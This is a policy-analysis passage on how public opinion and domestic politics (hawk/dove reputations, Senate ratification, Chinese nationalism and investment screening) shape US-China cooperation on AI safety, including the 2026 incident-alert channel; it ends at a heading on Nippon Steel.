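*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports survey experiments on whether Americans judge hawks more kindly than doves. In April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 (Mattes and Weeks, 2018, describes this experiment for general readers). The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Everyone read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half then read that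 Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and half that he had changed nothing.

The withdrawal raised disapproval of Richards by 35 percentage points when he was a dove and by 12 points when he was a hawk. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more heavily. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost approval. Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. People were more confident that a concession served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

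Even a hawk loses 12 points at first, though, and recovers them only if the rival reciprocates. A hawk who cares about popularity and doubts the rival's good faith does best to concede nothing, or too little to attract notice.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about AI agreements. Nobody in it attacked President Richards, whereas a real president's opponents would tell voters how to see the concession. The concession was also a one-sided troop withdrawal. An incident channel would bind both countries and require little of either, so a hawk or a dove would probably lose less support by agreeing to one.

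The reputation that helps hawks at home may also make rivals less likely to reciprocate their concessions. In a 2021 experiment, Americans read that a Russian leader was closing one of his country's seven Arctic bases. When the United States was the stronger power there, about 30% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. When Russia was the stronger power, fewer than one in five wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference. Chinese officials may likewise wonder whether Trump's offers are sincere, given his record, though the experiment tested only Americans.

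### What hawks gain in the Senate

Presidents need the support of senators as well as voters, at least for a formal treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves can also get arms control treaties through the Senate but have to offer more in return. Their evidence comes from a mathematical model and four treaties with Moscow rather than an experiment.

In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *f*. A leader's satisfaction is:

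*(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)*

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The second is the country's share of what the two powers are competing for, multiplied by *g*, which measures how much the leader cares about that competition. A hawk has a high *g*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country spends 20% and its rival 16%, and that a treaty would cut their spending to 15% and 9%. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 16%.

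| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*g* = 1) | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| Dove (*g* = 0.5) | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators who know less than the president about the rival can infer from a hawk's signature that the president expects compliance. A dove's signature is no evidence of this, because a dove wants to cut military spending anyway and prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats.

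A dove can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a senator who knows the subject and is clearly not a dove. That senator can demand a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

| Treaty | President | What the president gave | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | Submarine and bomber programmes that his administration wanted anyway | Approved 88 to 2 |
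| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | Growth of about 4% in the defence budget, up from the 3% he had requested | Withdrawn before a vote, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | Approved with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | A plan to spend $85 billion over ten years on modernising nuclear weapons | Approved 71 to 26 |

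The last two treaties make the best comparison because their terms were similar. The Senate easily approved Bush's Moscow Treaty, although critics complained that its verification was weak. Obama negotiated a new inspection system for New START, but he lost the support of the Republican senator he had courted through at least thirty exchanges and had to find another Republican to back the treaty.

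Four treaties are a small sample, and both Democratic presidents also faced worse relations with Moscow. Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. Party rivalry could also explain the pattern, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, since senators who distrust a dovish president and senators who want to deny the other party a victory both vote no. Democrats mostly support arms control, so they had little reason to obstruct Nixon or Bush.

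The model also leaves out voters and companies. Omitting voters is reasonable for New START, because 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty just before the vote. Few businesses lobby over missile limits, but an agreement on frontier models would directly affect some of the largest companies in the world, so leaving out companies would be a serious omission for AI.

In the model, moderate hawks can get a deal ratified most easily. They want to keep their country strong but will accept the smallest limit that the rival demands. More extreme hawks reject even that limit and sign nothing. This result applies closely to Trump. In 2018, when he was preparing to meet North Korea's leader, Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump's reputation might help him at home, while Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted that he had a hawk's advantage.

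### From Geneva to Washington

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first official talks between the United States and China on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides set no date for another round. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

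The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but the clearest commitments on AI came with Xi's state visit to Washington that September.

Alarm about AI had been growing in the United States that month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in protest at risks he considered reckless. A leading safety researcher there put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10%. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that they would slow some of their work.

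US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of trade consultations. By Friday the two governments had agreed to the alert system.

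The United States and China announced the outcome of their AI talks separately. The White House released its version late on Friday in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
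|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's English-language announcements, from the State Council and in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua, did not use the term and kept to "AI". Either Xi agreed to the term only in conversation, or the White House overstated what he had accepted.

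The difference could cause confusion about which accidents the channel covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people, which they do not think exist yet. A Chinese official reading the American text in the usual sense could conclude that the channel does not cover an accident with an ordinary model, although the Chinese text plainly does. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear when the channel should be used or what a warning should contain.

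Otherwise the two texts match closely, down to the phrase "risks and benefits". Negotiators had evidently agreed on the substance and left each government to present it at home in its own words. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, a description that stresses the benefits more than the dangers (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

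### What happened in November

Bessent set out his hopes for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Reuters reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

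Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. The article, a brief summary from a financial news service, lists no guardrails, so the phrase may describe an intention more than an agreement. The most specific reported result is the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which extends what Biden and Xi had said about nuclear weapons.

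The leaders discussed AI in November, as both governments had promised. It is less clear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue, where they could have compared testing methods or decided who would staff the channel. The governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

On paper, Trump has done more with China on AI than Biden did. His officials created a named dialogue and an incident channel, while Biden's held one meeting and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. This fits the saying that only Nixon could go to China. But AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime, and the heads of the leading American companies were publicly warning of catastrophe, so a dovish president in September 2026 might have made the same agreements.

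### Reactions in the United States

Some of the pressure on Trump came from people who wanted a stronger agreement. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator who votes with the Democrats, called for a treaty. A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. New START cleared that threshold by only a few votes, even after Obama had promised the $85 billion. The incident channel needed no Senate vote, which protected it from this kind of bargaining but also lets a later president drop it as easily as Trump adopted it.

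The administration's main argument to sceptics was Bessent's claim that the United States can safely talk to China about AI because it is ahead. This is a hawkish case for diplomacy because it presents the talks as a result of American strength. It may not persuade many voters, since few Americans think their country leads China in AI. The argument also works against more ambitious agreements, because a country that believes it is ahead can safely discuss accidents but has the most to lose from a limit on new models.

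Republican voters, especially MAGA supporters, are more wary of China than Democrats are, so a campaign against the talks would have had potential supporters. ABC News and Berkowitz mention no such campaign in their reports on the deal, but they wrote within hours of the announcement and would have missed one that formed later. By contrast, all 49 Republican senators opposed the World Health Organization's pandemic texts in 2024, when a Democrat was president.

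Party loyalty may explain much of that silence. A Republican senator who attacked the channel would have been attacking Trump, and a Democrat who disliked it had little reason to criticize him for talking to China too much. Kreps and colleagues found the same partisan pattern on arms control. This pattern gives Republican presidents room to negotiate even if voters do not care about a leader's reputation as a hawk.

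### Why the agreements were thin

The American public seems to have been a minor obstacle. Backlash is easiest to recognise when a government retreats from terms it had accepted, and there is no sign of that here. Bessent proposed an alert system on a Sunday, and both governments announced one that week. Trump also did little to hide his diplomacy. He gave Xi a state visit about six weeks before the midterm elections, and ABC News describes him as remarkably warm towards his guest. If fear of voters had been holding him back, the Shenzhen summit, held two weeks after the elections, should have produced much more than the Washington one, but it produced a little more at most.

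This evidence cannot rule out that nationalist opinion influenced the talks in less visible ways. Trump's advisers may never have suggested inspections of American AI companies because they expected a backlash. Nationalist opinion may also have limited Xi, whose domestic politics are harder to observe from outside.

Companies did not obstruct the channel either. ABC News reported that in the same week as the summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and emerging threats. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". The industry's position on binding limits was more mixed. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced his company's slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and endanger national security. Such warnings strengthen the case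 against restraint even when the speaker favours it. They don't show that companies blocked anything in September, though executives may have told officials something different in private.

Strategic distrust fits the record better. The two governments can send warnings, compare testing methods or state a principle about military decisions without trusting each other, because none of these steps would let a foreign inspector see a company's models or a military's systems. Under both Biden and Trump, cooperation stopped short of steps that would have needed verification. Washington also tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, which is hard to reconcile with growing trust. Sarah Kreps, one of the researchers behind the arms control study, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI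 for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Naming the office that answers the phone, or defining an "incident", would reveal very little to a rival, though. These gaps probably have less to do with distrust than with confusion in Washington over which agency is responsible for AI, and with leaders who wanted an announcement ready for a summit.

Trump's own views are part of the remaining explanation. Shortly before Xi's visit, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development. The same view made him reluctant to add guardrails in September and led him to speak in Shenzhen against regulation that would "stifle" the technology. He took this position before any campaign against the talks had formed and kept it when most Americans preferred caution, so opposition at home probably did not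 force it on him.

Distrust and Trump's views are hard to separate, since a president who thinks the winner takes everything has reason to expect his rival to cheat. The main evidence for giving distrust more weight is that Biden, who was readier to regulate AI, also got very little from Beijing. Trump's preferences may matter more in explaining the American side alone. In the arms control model, he looks more like the extreme hawk, who does not want a limit, than the moderate hawk, who can persuade the Senate to accept one. Voters would probably have allowed him to ask China for more than he did.

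## Nationalist pressure inside China

Xi Jinping faces no competitive election, and people in China cannot freely form a party or campaign against an agreement he signs, so organised opposition of the American or European kind barely exists unless the state tolerates it. Even so, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism limits how far they can compromise. They may be right, or they may be using the bargaining tactic Schelling described, in which a negotiator gains by pointing to constraints at home.

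### Protest as a signal

Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) and her longer book *Powerful Patriots* (2014) explain how nationalism can constrain unelected leaders. She argues that street protest is dangerous for an authoritarian government. Crowds that gather to denounce Japan may turn on Chinese officials, but if police break up a patriotic march, the government looks as if it sides with foreigners.

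Suppose, with invented numbers, that compromising in a dispute carries a 1% risk of serious unrest if the streets are quiet and a 10% risk if crowds have already marched in fifty cities. A leader who plans to compromise will therefore prevent protests. A foreign government that sees marches can infer that the leader probably does not intend to give way, and that giving way has become more dangerous. Stopping a protest early shows that the leader wants room to settle. Permitting protest therefore works much like an audience cost.

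The Chinese authorities have allowed some nationalist protests against the United States and prevented others. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, they let students march on American diplomatic buildings. After a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane in 2001, they kept students off the streets and released the American crew within two weeks.

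By the same logic, a Chinese government that wanted to refuse foreign inspection of its AI laboratories could let a campaign against inspectors grow and then cite it in the talks. Chinese analysts who wrote about the 2026 AI dialogue described no such campaign. Either officials wanted to keep their options open or few people cared about the issue.

The tactic can also backfire. *Future Crises* and a related report, *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, describe a survey of foreign policy experts in the Indo-Pacific, the United States and Britain. When a hypothetical crisis was kept private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. Learning about Chinese public opinion made them think China was more resolved. But Chinese publicity more often pushed experts towards approving a military response, or standing firm under economic punishment, than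 towards caution. Displays of Chinese anger over an AI agreement might likewise convince American officials both that Beijing was serious and that they should concede nothing.

### When a Chinese leader backs down

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on whether ordinary Chinese people disapprove when their government backs down in territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out. Approval also rose when people read that restraint now would bring success later, or were reminded of injustices foreigners had committed in the past.

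A leader who had publicly vowed that no foreigner would enter a Chinese AI laboratory would therefore suffer politically for signing an inspection agreement, while one who had only denounced foreign bullying would suffer little or not at all.

*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) examines which explanations make a concession easier to accept. In the 2015 experiment, Chinese respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. Quek and Johnston compared approval under five ways of handling the retreat with baseline support for conceding.

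| How the leader handles the concession | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Promises economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Appeals to China's identity as a peaceful nation | Higher |
| Points to the cost of conflict for China's development | Higher |
| Accepts mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Yields to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

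The leader backs down in every row, but he loses support only when he visibly submits to the United States. An AI agreement that came through the UN, or that officials defended as good for development, would look like the concessions people accepted. One that China signed to escape tighter American chip controls would look more like submission, although an economic threat may anger people less than a military one.

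Neither experiment concerned AI, and a testing protocol probably does not provoke the feelings that disputed islands do. Respondents may also have hidden their disapproval, a possibility Weiss and Dafoe examined in their appendix. If self-censorship weakened the effects they measured, breaking an explicit promise provokes more disapproval than their results imply.

### Is nationalism rising?

Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, found no surge of nationalism in the Beijing Area Study, a series of surveys of the city's residents, with data from 1998 to 2015. Commentators often cite such a surge, especially among the young, to explain China's harder foreign policy. From 2002 the survey asked whether people agreed that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, that China was better than most countries, and that everyone should support their government even when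 it is wrong. According to ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings*, strong agreement with the first and third statements fell sharply by 2015, while strong agreement with the second rose slightly.

People born after 1978 were less nationalistic than their elders in every round of the survey. The share of them who strongly preferred Chinese citizenship rose from about half in 2007 to more than 70% in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics. By 2015, barely a quarter strongly agreed with the nationalist statements. Dislike of Japan and the United States hardly changed after 2000, despite the 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet and the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu/Senkaku islands.

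Fear of giving the wrong answer probably does not explain the decline. Patriotic answers are the safe ones in China, so if people had become more cautious as the state tightened its control of speech, strong agreement with patriotic statements should have risen. A larger weakness is that the data cover only Beijing, which is richer and better educated than most of the country, although a national survey in 2008 gave almost identical results. The data also stop before the trade war, the chip controls and Covid-19.

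Johnston's finding is also compatible with a lot of vocal nationalism online. Asia Society's *Generation N* lists what observers count as evidence of rising nationalism, including meme wars, boycotts of foreign brands, and bloggers celebrating the assassination of the Japanese politician Shinzo Abe. These acts are very different, and a small number of people can carry out most of them.

Even people who favour tough measures often accept soft ones. *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) describes an earlier survey on the island disputes in which more than 57% accepted a negotiated compromise, more than 61% accepted UN arbitration, and 41% thought sending troops should be an option in a crisis over the Diaoyu islands. Answers like these leave a government free to choose either approach. A more democratic China would not necessarily be easier to deal with, since urban Chinese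 who favour democracy tend to be more nationalistic. Zhong (2020) set out to explain this pattern in *Why Do Chinese Democrats Tend to Be More Nationalistic*.

### Unequal gains and equal standing

Public opinion in China may even be easier to satisfy than in the United States, because the Chinese expect their country's power to grow. In *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024) predicted that people in a rising power would support economic cooperation with its rival more than people in a declining one, because the rising power will have more say over the rules later. They surveyed 4,394 people in China and the United States between December 2020 and February 2021, gave them information about how the balance of power would probably change, and asked about a trade agreement between the two countries. The results supported the prediction.

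Someone who expects China to overtake the United States can accept joint AI rules today, expecting China to help rewrite them later. But a cap on frontier models would remove that prospect if it locked in American companies' lead. Attitudes to trade may also be a poor guide to attitudes to AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones.

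American policy can also weaken Chinese support for cooperation. The three experiments in *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) showed that learning about American trade barriers made Chinese people less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States, but part was broader. Chip controls are the nearest equivalent in AI, so each new restriction may lower support for working with Americans on safety, even if safety officials from the two countries keep talking.

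The wish for equal treatment is plain in newer surveys. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026, and The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* gives their predictions of how the trade conflict would end:

| Expected outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| A balanced agreement with low tariffs on both sides | 57% |
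| Great concessions by the United States | 29% |
| No compromise | 9% |
| Great concessions by China | 5% |

In the same survey, 62% wanted their government to retaliate in a new trade war even if that harmed China's economy. People under 40 were again somewhat milder, with 57% favoring retaliation compared with 63% of older people. Asked for the best response to American limits on chip sales, 40% chose restricting exports of rare earths (metals that many electronics makers need), 35% chose investing in China's own chip industry, and only 4% chose negotiating.

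This hostility can ease quickly. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, covers a survey that was under way when Trump and Xi reached a tentative trade deal. Answers before and after the deal differed enough for the Council to conclude that attitudes respond to events.

### How Chinese experts discuss the American talks

Equal standing is a recurring demand in Chinese commentary on the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, provided that both sides do it. She said China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and warned against using security as a reason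 to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

American officials made this harder by how they promoted the talks at home. Bessent, who regularly argued that America could talk because it was ahead, told CNBC that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that Xi had been very surprised by America's progress. To a Chinese nationalist, such remarks make a joint precaution look like terms that the leading country sets for the one behind.

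Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a more flattering interpretation of the same comments, describing them as the first public American acknowledgement that China is an equal competitor. It is more critical of Bessent's plan to put American "best practices" and values into AI models and spread them to the world, which it interprets as an attempt to write global norms.

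In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that some Chinese officials at first saw the safety argument as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Officials who changed their minds when the danger became concrete were acting more from strategic distrust than from nationalism, which would have given them a reason to reject the American warning whatever its merits.

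The remaining suspicion is partly a fear of being shut out. Xiao, Sun and colleagues warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if officials see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss. Sun adds that cooperation should not create a "G2", a world run by two powers. The Chinese government prefers to give the UN the central role, which would help it avoid both American rules and the appearance of a private deal with Washington.

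These writers mostly come from state-linked universities and institutes, and many have dealt with American counterparts for years. Tsinghua and Brookings alone have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. Their articles are better evidence of what the government permits people to say than of what its security agencies think. Lee describes a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters" over whether to buy American AI chips, and the hawks seldom publish their case in English.

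### China's AI safety body

China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was designed for both domestic and foreign audiences. It first appeared in public at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of well-connected experts who spent years bringing ideas from foreign safety debates into Chinese policy. They include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

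The association links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. By mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had £50 million a year and more than 100 people. It did not test models, though several of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and keep development first at home.

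Only one Chinese company signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and two more joined later. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version from an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry. This shows that a safety commitment can spread faster in China when it has a Chinese sponsor. It does not prove that the companies objected to a foreign text, since they may simply have followed the ministry.

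Concern about catastrophe is not taboo at home either. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that more powerful AI would "eliminate" humans if they did nothing. Chinese leaders' focus on AI mainly for economic growth has been the more immediate limit on the association. Engagement is also awkward for Americans because Washington has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to it.

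### Can the state sign what it wants?

A sceptic could argue that this public opinion matters little, because the party can stop protests, delete posts and tell newspapers what to print. Past crises give this view some support. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) argues from three decades of disputes that China tends to back down when it risks a major clash, while keeping up heavy rhetoric. This fits the finding that people forgive bluster.

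State control has limits, however. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, found that popular nationalism reduced imports and direct investment from Japan during the 2012 island dispute, and that citizens' support for the government depended on how they weighed the conflict. *Twisted tongue* (2025), a study of the sudden end of China's strict Covid controls in December 2022, argues that propaganda works less well when officials have to contradict what they said before. On AI, though, the government would have little to take back. Just before the May summit, the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, was already describing AI safety as a challenge China shared with the United States.

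Public nationalism probably does little to limit the kind of agreement that exists now. Xi could agree to an incident channel or a principle on human control without worrying much about public opinion. Foreign inspection of model weights would be harder to accept, but the first resistance would probably come from security agencies rather than the public. Public nationalism would matter more if the deal looked like surrender to an American ultimatum, or if Xi's rivals in the party used it against him.

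Nobody outside the leadership can check how often fear of nationalist backlash shapes its decisions. Censors remove posts that are too nationalist as well as posts that are too critical, so the anger visible online partly reflects what they allow, and silence may mean contentment, indifference or deleted posts. The surveys cover trade, disputed islands and general attitudes, but no experiment has described the same AI inspection scheme to some Chinese respondents as a UN plan, to others as a joint plan and to others as a condition set by the United States. A survey company could run such an experiment only if the authorities tolerated the question.

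## How foreign investment screening gives opposition legal force

Nationalist anger can stop a foreign deal only if someone has the power to block it. Many governments have created that power over company purchases through investment screening, which lets officials block a foreign buyer or attach conditions to the sale. Private companies own most of the models, chips and laboratories that AI cooperation would involve, so officials can also use laws written for takeovers to decide whether foreigners may take part in it.

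### How an American review works

The Treasury secretary chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which has nine members, most of them heads of government departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes the committee's procedure.

If a Gulf state's fund wanted to buy 30% of an American AI company holding personal data on millions of users, the law would require a filing, because a foreign government would gain a substantial interest in a business with sensitive data. The parties could send a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. Most filings are voluntary, and companies often make them because clearance normally protects a deal from later challenge, whereas the government can review an unreported deal at any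 time. In 2025, for example, Trump ordered a Chinese company to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in 2020.

The committee then assesses the risk. Intelligence officials examine the threat from the buyer, for example whether the fund passes technology to China. The committee also considers what the buyer could exploit, such as a board seat that gives access to model weights, and how badly that would damage national security. If doubts remain, officials investigate for up to 45 more days. In 2025 they investigated 55% of notices, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

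If officials find a risk, they can negotiate conditions. The fund might keep its shares but hand its votes to an American proxy approved by the committee. A security officer might have to authorise every visit by a foreign national. When no conditions are enough, the companies usually abandon the deal. If they don't, the committee refers it to the president, who has 15 days to make a decision and must announce it. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and that no other law deals with the danger adequately. Presidents had blocked 11 deals by April 2026.

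Until that announcement, the public sees almost nothing of the process. The law bars CFIUS from publishing what companies file, and the committee won't confirm that a filing exists. Outsiders can usually join the debate only after a company, a rival or a journalist makes the deal public.

### Dubai Ports World

Dubai Ports World, a port operator owned by the emirate of Dubai, wanted to buy P&O, a British firm that ran cargo terminals in several American ports. According to the case study *Unbounded or Overbalancing*, Dubai Ports World contacted the committee in October 2005, before it had approached P&O. The committee cleared the purchase on 17 January 2006. By then, according to Beisecker's *DP World and U.S. Port Security*, the international press had mentioned the purchase at least 162 times, but Congress had shown no concern.

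The uproar began on 11 February, when the Associated Press reported that a country with ties to the September 11 hijackers would gain influence over American ports. Eller & Co., a Florida company that had a joint venture with P&O in Miami, lobbied Democrats in Congress to stop the sale. Senator Charles Schumer denounced the sale at New York harbour two days after the article, and the radio host Michael Savage called the affair "Portgate".

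Much of the anger rested on the mistaken belief, repeated in headlines, that whole ports were being sold. Dubai Ports World was buying only the right to operate particular terminals. In New Orleans, for instance, P&O was one of eight terminal operators. The Coast Guard and the customs service would still have been responsible for security, and American union members would still have handled the cargo.

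The buyer's nationality mattered more than foreign ownership itself. In one Gallup poll, 71% of Americans accepted British companies owning cargo operations in American ports. In another, 63% of people who followed the Dubai story very closely strongly opposed the deal, compared with 20% of those who paid little attention. Coverage may have hardened opinion, but people who already disliked the deal also had more reason to follow it.

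Congress was in recess that month, so members facing elections in November met angry voters at home. George W. Bush threatened to veto any bill against the deal, and Jim Kolbe, a Republican congressman who supported the deal, said the threat made matters worse. On 8 March the House Appropriations Committee voted 62 to 2 to block the purchase. The Los Angeles Times article *House Panel Votes to Block Takeover of Port Facilities* reported that the committee attached the measure to a bill funding the war. This made it harder for Bush to use his veto. The company said the next day that it would give up the American terminals, and in December it agreed to sell them to the insurer AIG.

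In a talk summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Congressman Kolbe Speaks on Dubai Ports World* (2006), Kolbe, one of the two dissenters, blamed growing xenophobia and "talking heads" on radio and cable television. He also said that most of his constituents came round once he had explained his vote, although he may have overestimated how many he persuaded.

This is a clear case of backlash. The government had accepted the deal, and neither the terms nor the buyer's conduct changed before Congress turned against it. However, a company with a commercial interest helped start the campaign, and the opponents only had to threaten legislation.

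### How outcry rewrote the law

Members of Congress introduced more than two dozen bills on foreign investment after the ports dispute, and in February 2007 the House passed a reform of the screening process by 423 votes to 0, as the Congressional Research Service reported that year. The resulting law was one of three that Congress passed after alarm about a particular group of investors:

| Law | What worried Congress | What changed |
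|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Japanese purchases of defence-related firms | The president could block a foreign takeover |
| 2007 | Dubai Ports World | CFIUS itself gained a basis in statute |
| 2018 | Chinese state-backed investment | Reviews extended to some minority stakes in firms with critical technology, infrastructure or personal data, and to property near military sites |

The 2018 law matters most for AI because it extended review to foreign investments that don't give the investor control of the company. A stake of a few percent can be enough if it brings a board seat or access to technical information.

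Other governments built similar systems. The European Union adopted common rules in 2019 that let member states and the European Commission comment on one another's cases but left the decision to the country concerned. In late 2025 EU negotiators agreed to require every member state to have a screening system. Britain's law, in force since 2022, makes buyers notify the government of many purchases in 17 sectors, including AI. China's current review rules date from 2021. American officials encouraged the trend among allies, and in 2025 they wrote commitments on investment security into trade agreements for the first time, according to CFIUS's annual report.

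### Whether the other country plays fair

People may object to a foreign buyer because they fear for their jobs or safety, or because the buyer's country would not allow the same purchase in reverse. In *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017) used survey experiments in the United States and China to test whether this lack of reciprocity affects opposition. Some were conjoint experiments, which separated the effect of reciprocity from that of the buyer's nationality. The researchers found that reciprocity was an important influence on opposition to foreign purchases.

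This suggests that hostility to foreign participation in AI projects depends partly on reciprocity. An American who would reject Chinese engineers at a testing centre in California might accept them if American engineers had the same access in Shanghai. The same attitude can also make one screening dispute lead to another, because a government that blocks a purchase gives the other country's public a reason to want the next one blocked. The experiments measured opinions about company takeovers, but an inspection site could provoke stronger feelings about secrecy that equal access wouldn't settle.

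### Nippon Steel and the golden share

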